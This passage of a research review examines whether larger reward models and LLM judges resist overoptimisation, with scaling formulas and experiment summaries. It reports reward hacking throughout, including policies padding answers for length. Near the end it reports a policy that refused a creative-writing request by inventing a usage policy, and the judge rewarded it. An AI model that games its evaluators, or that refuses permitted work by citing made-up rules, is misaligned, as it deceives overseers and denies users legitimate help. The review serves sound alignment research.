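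*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that label errors are pervasive in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels, and argues that reward models memorise wrong patterns which the policy then exploits. *Command A* (2025), a report on a large language model, says that its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% label noise in the training data for reward models with 1.1 billion parameters lowered the gold reward for every algorithm tested. Because these reward models were all one size, the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller network would suffer less.

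Theory also gives reasons to expect memorised errors to cause harm. A classifier that reproduces every training label is wrong at each mislabelled example. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that as the dataset grows, these errors appear in every region of the input space, even if the classifier is right about nearly all new inputs. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions under which a small amount of label noise leaves any classifier that fits its training data perfectly open to attack across a whole region. But it notes that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would explain.

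*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that mistakes by human labellers did less harm than random label flips at the same rate. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore exaggerate the danger of a large reward model.

A policy is also unlikely to exploit an error that comes from a single memorised pair. A reward model may overrate one particular 100-word summary, but the policy will almost never write that exact summary. The danger is greater if the network learns a cue that carries over to other outputs.

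Networks can learn such cues from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. One to three altered images, out of at least 50,000, were enough for networks to associate some patterns with that class, and accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. Similarly, a reward model might learn to favour an unusual phrase from three comparisons in which the preferred answer happened to contain it. A policy could then add that phrase to every answer.

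Studies disagree on whether larger networks learn spurious cues more readily. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) examined image classifiers that fitted their training data perfectly. Larger classifiers made more errors on rare groups of images for which a common cue, such as the background, was misleading, when training gave those groups extra weight. Without the extra weight, classifiers of every size did badly on them. Yang and colleagues found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare cues more easily.

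If memorised mistakes are the main problem, small reward models should have the greatest advantage over large ones when labels are noisy and training makes many passes over a small dataset. That advantage should shrink when labels are clean or training makes only one pass.

### Directions that the training data never use

A narrower reward model might also be safer because it responds to fewer features. If a reward model gives zero weight to some direction in its last layer, a policy cannot increase its reward by moving its outputs along that direction.

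However, a direction that the training data never use doesn't automatically have zero weight. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks whose training inputs vary in only some of the available directions. Training never changes the first-layer weights along the other directions, so these weights keep their random initial values and the network still responds to them. If $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions are unused and $k$ of the $m$ units are active, the slope of the output along the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

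$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half of the directions are unused and half of the units are active, this is about 0.35. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, with enough unused directions, a small change along a single one of them can reverse the network's answer on many inputs.

Their proofs cover two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns, and their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deeper networks. A reward model starts from a language model's weights rather than random ones, but a similar problem can arise. If some property of the text never varies in the human comparisons, training may leave the network's response to that property roughly as it was after pretraining.

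Melamed and colleagues found two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights, and the other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If weight decay removes 0.01% of a weight at each step and the data never affect that weight, 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps. Low effective rank on the training comparisons is therefore not enough to protect a reward model. Something must also remove the network's response to the unused directions, such as weight decay, pruning or a deliberately narrow layer like an information bottleneck.

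### The law of robustness

Large networks can memorise more mistakes, but they can also fit them with less distortion. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. If a network $f$ with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

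$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error is below it.

The proof uses the fact that, under many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A particular function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore fits $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to be likely to fit the labels. Rearranging this gives the bound.

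For 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, about 100,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes about 100 million. The law also implies that halving the minimum steepness takes four times as many parameters. If the 7-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models of Coste and colleagues fitted the same noisy data equally closely, the minimum steepness would be about 14 times as high for the smaller model. A steep reward model can give very different scores to similar outputs, which creates more opportunities for exploitation.

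Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on recognising handwritten digits. The law suggests that a robust classifier for this task needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative because it depends on guesses about the noise and the data's true dimension.

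The theorem makes assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, and text may not meet them. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, for any distribution on a bounded space. The original theorem uses squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extends such laws to common classification losses. These results show that a small network can't be smooth if it fits the noise, but they don't guarantee that a large one will be smooth.

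The law does not apply to a network too small to fit the noise. It also does not apply to a large network if its developers stop training before it starts to fit the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. Training a small network to imitate a large one, called distillation, helps little, because it improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size.

The law is therefore compatible with the claim that small networks resist label noise. Together, the law and the claim suggest that medium-sized reward models are the most exploitable, because they have enough capacity to fit the wrong labels but too little to fit them smoothly. If an experiment compares only two sizes, either one could then look more exploitable, depending on where the two fall relative to this peak in exploitability. If training makes only one pass over the data, the reward model may never fit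 the noise, and there may be no peak.

### Which features does a smaller model lose?

Weight decay can help and harm at once. Yang and colleagues found that it weakened the influence of rare spurious cues, and in the theory of Melamed and colleagues it removes the response to unused directions. But it also reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. When Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay 20-fold in image classifiers with no narrow layer, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between attacks and class overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so attacks increasingly followed the pattern crowding predicts.

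Representing fewer features can go with greater robustness. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones, while networks with ordinary training kept all 100 in two of the four settings. This result is partly built into the design, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and an attack could change the input by several times the size of a weak feature. The experiment also shows only that training for robustness removes fragile features, which doesn't imply that every network with fewer features is robust.

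In the pentagon example, whether losing capacity makes the network safer depends on which features it keeps. If it drops tone and notation, the two neighbours of feature 1, the other three can spread out to 120 degrees apart, where each pair has an overlap of −0.5. No other feature can then raise the readout for a valid argument, so the exploit is gone. If the network instead keeps all five features but has only one dimension to store them in, it is no safer. At least three of them must point the same way, with an overlap of 1, so the network can't distinguish them.

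Ordinary training does not distinguish genuine features from spurious ones. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept the features that did most to reduce the training loss, and a small reward model would probably do the same. It would drop an odd phrase that appeared in three comparisons, but it might also drop a rare, genuine sign of quality, such as whether a citation supports its claim. It would keep length, because length helps to predict so many choices. A smaller reward model should therefore be less exploitable through rare quirks and more exploitable through common cues that are easy to produce. Whether it is easier or harder to exploit overall should depend on whether the lost capacity had held spurious features or had kept useful ones separate.

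## Do larger reward models resist optimisation better in controlled experiments?

Between 2022 and 2024, four research teams varied the size of a reward model, or of a network that does the same job. All four found that larger ones held up better under optimisation. The reason is less clear, because a larger reward model has more parameters, starts from a better language model and predicts the comparisons more accurately, and any of these could explain the result.

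### A thousandfold range of sizes

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, of which they used 90,000 to train the proxy reward models and kept 10,000 to measure loss. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while the policy had 1.2 billion in every comparison of proxy sizes. The labels contained no noise, because the output with the higher gold reward was always labelled as better. Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in reinforcement learning because they had found that its only effect was like that of stopping earlier. To make scores comparable, they shifted them so that the initial policy averaged zero, and they scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

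Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell, but individual prompts did not always follow this pattern. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, best-of-n with 10 samples returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it returned a definition of a pothole. This had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer, so the gold reward is itself only a rough measure of quality.

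### The two laws

Gao and colleagues looked for formulas that describe the average curves. They measured optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both formulas, the coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both coefficients vary with the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

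The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score, but this is the position of the peak, not its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

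The table shows the effect of lowering $b$ while $a$ stays at 1. The values are illustrative, not measured.

| $b$ | Best-of-n: KL at peak | Best-of-n: peak gold reward | RL: KL at peak | RL: peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 403 | 5.02 |

In best-of-n, halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the peak reward and moves the peak from 1 nat (about 6 draws) to 4 nats (about 147 draws). At 4 nats, the reward model with $b = 0.5$ has lost its entire gain. In reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends on $b$ through an exponent, so even a small reduction in $b$ moves the peak a long way.

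In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew, dropping by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. The value of $a$ also changed with size for best-of-n, but a single value was enough for all sizes in reinforcement learning, so the whole advantage of a larger reward model there is its lower $b$.

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, $\log d$ is zero and the reinforcement learning formula gives a reward of $a$. The fitted law therefore implies that reward models of every size are equally good after 1 nat of optimisation, and that larger ones do better only after that. The law is unreliable below 1 nat, where it gives a higher reward to the model with the higher $b$ and has an infinite slope at zero. Gao and colleagues say that it probably doesn't hold near the origin.

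### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, the independent noise described earlier slows the policy's improvement without reversing it. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the true value on ordinary inputs but not on extreme ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

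They connect $a$ with regressional Goodhart. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and how far $a$ falls below the slope of that line measures how much of the optimisation selects for noise.

A theoretical result makes this easier to see. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain in reward under the best possible policy for a given KL penalty. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, a straight line in $d$ with a slope of $1.41\sigma$. If the proxy and the gold reward both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, the same calculation gives a gold reward of

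$$R(d) = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma\,d$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and a correlation of 0.7, $a$ is about 1 and $b$ is 0, so the line never bends.

The bend must therefore have another source, which Gao and colleagues expect to be mostly extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the policy's outputs become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the proxy becomes less accurate. On this reading, the fall in $b$ means that larger reward models score unfamiliar outputs more accurately.

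This interpretation is plausible, but the fitted curves can't confirm it, because omitted features, crowded features, memorised labels, or noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution allows could each bend a curve down. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the gold reward can grow exponentially with the size of the proxy's errors. A lower $b$ may therefore mean that a few very large errors disappeared, not that the reward model improved in general. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for policies that can.

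### Does size matter only through the loss?

Reward models that are larger or trained on more data usually have a lower loss on held-out comparisons (validation loss). Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced them. If so, capacity affects exploitation only through validation loss. Pruning a reward model or narrowing one of its layers would make it less robust only if the loss rose, and more robust only if the loss fell.

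To test this, they trained reward models with many combinations of size and data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers then compared each model's validation loss with the gold reward it produced at best-of-1,000, and described the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

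If the hypothesis is right, data can replace size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. The coefficient for data is about twice as large as the one for parameters, so doubling the data raises accuracy as much as multiplying the parameters by 4.4. This ratio is not universal, since accuracy on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

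A strict version of the hypothesis is doubtful because loss, like accuracy, is an average over ordinary pairs, so it can miss the rare, highly scored outputs that best-of-n finds. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, but some with lower losses did.

These findings are compatible if the hypothesis holds only for averages. Most of the points that Gao and colleagues compared were averages over several seeds, which hide differences between individual models. They also measured the gold reward at one level of optimisation, about 5.9 nats, where two reward models can have equal scores even if the gold reward is still rising for one and falling for the other.

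### Noisy labels and repeated training

The experiments by Gao and colleagues are a poor test of the argument that small reward models are safer because they can't memorise mistakes. The labels contained no random errors, so there was little to memorise. In a test of repetition, four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher one. But the reward models had learned hardly anything from 2,000 comparisons, since their loss was 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

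Coste and colleagues ran a harder test, training reward models for five passes over 46,000 comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped. Small reward models should do best under these conditions if memorisation is the main problem. Yet best-of-n results across the three proxy sizes followed a trend similar to the one Gao and colleagues found.

This is the best evidence in these experiments against the view that small reward models are harder to exploit because of what they can't learn. But with only three sizes tested, the experiments would miss a peak in exploitability between them. If the largest proxies fitted few of the wrong labels in five passes, the test was also milder than it seems.

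The noise itself did matter. Without it, the researchers found it hard to observe overoptimisation in best-of-n at all, even with 12,500 draws.

Their reinforcement learning results are harder to compare across sizes. The policy moved more slowly when optimised against a large reward model, so the researchers doubled the training for the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies from 3,000 steps to 6,000. After an equal number of steps, a policy that has moved less has had less opportunity to exploit errors, which can make the reward model look robust. Comparing at equal KL divergence avoids this problem, and best-of-n does so automatically because every reward model chooses among the same number of samples.

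### What ensembles reveal about the errors

The main purpose of Coste and colleagues' work was to test ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score each output together. They combined five models of the same size in three ways:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five scores, which they call worst-case optimisation.
- The mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

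Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising variance between scores eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n. Using the mean score did not when labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates an output can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

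Ensembles also give a clue about how errors change with size. Averaging removes errors that differ from one model to the next but not errors that all the models share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that a large enough ensemble performs as well as the gold reward if the errors are unbiased, and that exploitation persists if the members share errors.

With noisy labels and best-of-n, averaging five reward models helped most at the largest size. The mean beat the single models on 57.7% of prompts at 7 million parameters, 57.8% at 44 million and 72.3% at 1.3 billion. One explanation is that small reward models share mistakes, such as favouring length, while the mistakes of large ones differ more from model to model. That would fit the prediction that a smaller reward model is more exploitable through common cues and less through rare ones. The pattern is weaker in reinforcement learning,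 where the mean won on 50.8% of prompts at 7 million parameters and 56.2% at 1.3 billion, with standard deviations of about 3.5 points.

The outputs show how a common cue can affect a policy's answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single 44-million-parameter reward model named the right airport, then repeated with slight rewording that it was "a major hub for a variety of airlines" until the answer filled a long paragraph. Policies trained against ensembles gave shorter answers but still got many facts wrong.

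### Smaller models rely more on length

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured the reliance on length directly. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

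$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

An output has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the initial policy $\pi_0$, so a single network serves as both policy and reward model.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three algorithms and seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the policy can move. They had GPT-4, a much larger language model, judge whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset, and used this in place of a gold reward.

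The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately and moved further from its starting point under the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO, one of the three algorithms. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these curves well, but a parabola in $d$, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about equally well.

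To measure reliance on length, Rafailov and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by a summary's length. The share was much higher for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and it was also higher when the settings kept the policy close to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has limited capacity or can't move far from its starting point.

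This result fits the omitted-features mechanism best of those so far, because it identifies a specific cue, length, that is common in human comparisons and easy to produce. But the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimised when its training included a correction for length, so length was not the only problem.

The policy and the reward model change size together in this design, so a small model may write worse summaries simply because it is a worse writer. Gao and colleagues had tested policy size separately by optimising policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This suggests that the trend with direct alignment comes from the implicit reward and not from the policy's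 writing ability, although two policy sizes are limited evidence.

Rafailov and colleagues' results also count against the strict equal-loss hypothesis. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to summary quality. Across all sizes, more accurate models trained with IPO produced somewhat better summaries, but only because larger models were more accurate and also wrote better summaries.

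### Reward models trained on human choices

Bai and colleagues used human comparisons and no gold model. They split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one, the train model, then scored its outputs with the other, the test model. The two scores agreed at first, but later the train model's score rose above the test model's, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the train model.

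Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. They concluded that larger reward models are more robust.

Bai and colleagues' evidence that larger reward models resist optimisation better is fairly indirect. One of their main observations is that scores from larger test models rose more steeply from the smallest policy to the largest. This means that larger reward models are better at telling good policies from bad ones, which is different from resisting a policy that optimises against them. More relevantly, training against the smaller reward models eventually led to poor performance, as measured by a 52-billion-parameter test model, but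 the policies in those runs were also smaller. Bai and colleagues also caution that train and test models may share failures, in which case the gap between the models' scores understates the exploitation.

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues trained reward models to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. When they raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the largest. The small model apparently had to get worse at judging helpfulness to get better at judging harmlessness, as one would expect if it had too little capacity for the features that both skills need.

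### More data and fewer wrong labels

Newer studies with gold models have mostly looked at the amount of training data and label noise rather than reward model size. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reused Coste and colleagues' setup with 44-million-parameter proxies. They trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either 0% or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each run with four seeds. Best-of-n led to more overoptimisation when labels were noisy and when there was less data.

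Their individual runs varied more than a smooth law suggests. For some reward models, the gold reward fell from the first extra draw, while for others it stayed flat or declined and then rose at high numbers of draws. Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as the number of draws grows. The theorem needs a further condition, such as the true reward having a single peak as the proxy score rises. If the true reward rises and falls several times, its average can too.

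Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a scaling law for the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues had not. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy in one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the peak gold reward it reached with up to 8,192 draws. The peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range, so the returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly.

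Without label noise, the formula for how the peak grows with data fit all three proxy sizes, accounting for 97 to 99% of the variation. It fit slightly less well when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. This noise was more realistic than random flips because it mostly affected pairs whose gold rewards were close. Since the fits describe growth with data at each size, they do not by themselves establish that a 4-billion-parameter proxy has a higher peak than a smaller one.

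Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit on what any policy can gain, however it uses the comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and $p$ is the chance that a given output is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The formula does not include the network's size, but any limit this suggests on how much capacity can help may not apply to real reward models. The proof assumes that outputs have independent rewards, so comparing two outputs gives no information about a third. A real reward model generalises from one text to similar ones, and a larger network may do this better.

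Later work has added little about size itself. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an overview from October 2026, still relies on Gao and colleagues and on Rafailov and colleagues for its entry on reward model size, and lists no later measurement there. Researchers have meanwhile begun similar experiments with reward models that write out a verdict instead of giving a score, as in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026).

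### What else changes with size

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, part of the large proxies' advantage could come from their resemblance to the gold model. Both used the GPT-3 architecture, and a proxy with 3 billion parameters is closer in size to the 6-billion-parameter gold model than a proxy with 3 million is. Larger proxies may therefore share more of the gold model's errors, which this design can't detect. This resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because in later studies Coste and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from separate projects, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge much smaller models.

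The trend may also not extend to very small networks. Gao and colleagues trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the pattern. If a reward model's scores were pure noise, best-of-n would return a random draw, and the policy would get neither better nor worse. A very small reward model can therefore be hard to exploit simply because it has learned nothing, so low exploitation is only an advantage if the gold reward also rises.

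None of these experiments made a reward model smaller by removing parts of it, which is the most important limitation in applying their results to pruning and unused units. Each size began as a separately pretrained language model. A reward model with 3 billion parameters has more room for features than one with 3 million, but it also inherits a much better knowledge of language. Pruning 90% of the weights in a large reward model might preserve most of that knowledge, so the pruned model may not behave like one that was small from the start.

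The number of parameters also does not determine how many of them a reward model uses. A large network can have both more units in use and more spare units than a small one. The fall in $b$ with size could come from the additional units in use, or from the spare ones if the extra room lets a network keep its features further apart. Parameter counts alone cannot separate these explanations, because the numbers of used and spare units grow together.

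## Does the advantage of size hold for recent reward models?

Recent reward models are mostly larger than those in the controlled experiments, and some generate a written verdict instead of a score. Size still helps in most comparisons between models from the same family, but differences in training data and method can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. Many of the new results measure how good a policy becomes rather than how much it exploits its reward model.

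### Judges that write a verdict

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) applies the gold-model design to judges, which are language models that read two texts and write which one is better. The task was creative writing. The gold judge has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes labeled as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to label about 21,800 other pairs, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. All models in the main experiments are from the Qwen3 family.

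They trained two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges output just "A" or "B" and were trained to imitate the gold labels. Reasoning judges write out their reasoning before the verdict and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct verdict.

A policy then learned from each judge. It wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely. Every 10 steps, the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A policy rated $D$ points above another should win this share of comparisons:

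$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, the share is 64%.

The table shows gold ratings for a policy with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the five best-rated stages of each run. The figure for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge is derived from the published gap between the two kinds of judge.

| Judge size | Trained by an answer-only judge | Trained by a reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
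| 4 billion | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |

With answer-only judges, the policy improved with each increase in judge size. The largest judge's policy scored 163 points higher than that of the smallest judge in the table, so it should win 72% of comparisons between the two. With reasoning judges, the policy did best when the judge had 8 billion parameters.

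The drop from 8 to 14 billion parameters may be chance. It is only 51 points, or a 57% win rate, and the researchers ran each combination once. When they fitted a trend to all 16 matched runs, the typical error was also 51 points. In that fit, doubling the judge's size added 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges.

A high gold rating does not prove that a judge is hard to exploit. In the six best runs, the gold rating peaked between steps 420 and 460, and the main records end at about step 460. Those policies may still have been improving, so the study can't show when overoptimisation would have begun. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, weakening the penalty for moving away from the initial policy raised the peak gold rating, which suggests that exploitation was not yet the main constraint.

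The fall after the peak is more informative about exploitation. From peak to final stage, policies trained by answer-only judges lost 60 points on average, and policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130. One run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge shows textbook overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from about 1,810 to 1,970, while its gold rating fell from about 800 to 500. (These ratings come from a different set of comparisons, so they do not match the scale of the table.)

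### More accurate judges, worse policies

Reasoning judges predicted held-out gold labels more accurately than answer-only judges of the same size. But policies trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons, the exception being the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters.

The same thing happened within the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier copy trained the better policy. Both copies were the same size, so this is further evidence against the strict equal-loss hypothesis, although it concerns accuracy rather than loss. Accuracy was measured on pairs of stories by Reddit users, and the policy's stories became less like these as its training went on.

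Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the advantage of size did not hold when only the smaller judge reasoned. They trained Qwen3 judges to predict the scores of a gold judge, then trained policies against those judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly, while a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking.

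In both studies, the better judges worked like the gold judge, which may explain why they did better. The gold judge was answer-only in the creative-writing study and used reasoning in the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that their reasoning judges had to learn from the gold judge's written reasoning, because rewarding them only for correct scores was not enough. A judge trained to resemble the gold judge may share its errors, and then a high gold rating can hide exploitation of those errors.

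The successful policy, which had 8 billion parameters, refused the user's request, made up a usage policy that forbade it, and then declared the refusal appropriate. The gold judge gave these answers high scores. They also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much more capable model, on a benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge. The policy had learned to exploit an error that a 4-billion-parameter judge shared with a judge 30 times its nominal size, so using a larger judge would not necessarily have removed the error.

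Raychev and colleagues checked their results with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from a policy trained by an answer-only judge and one from a policy trained by a reasoning judge. The answer-only policies' stories won 42 comparisons, 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the overall win rate runs from 42% to 63%, so the check is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better.

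The audit does cast doubt on the size of the gap. Based on the gold ratings, the answer-only side should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from the gold judge's own preferences. Another sign is that one highly rated policy, trained by a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, began 94% of its stories with the same line. The audit did not compare judges of different sizes, so the finding that larger judges train better policies still depends only on the gold judge's ratings.

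### Larger reward models that give a score

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four ordinary reward models, which give each output a score, on the same 82,000 comparisons. The four started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest.

They then used reward models from this series to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Their main test was Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult requests. Its scores can be corrected for style, such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the best corrected score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much lower with the correction than without it, so part of its apparent improvement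 came from style.

The training curves suggested the same cause. When trained against the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, while with the largest, its answer length was much more stable. Rafailov and colleagues had found that small models rely on length, and this result extends their finding to far larger ones.

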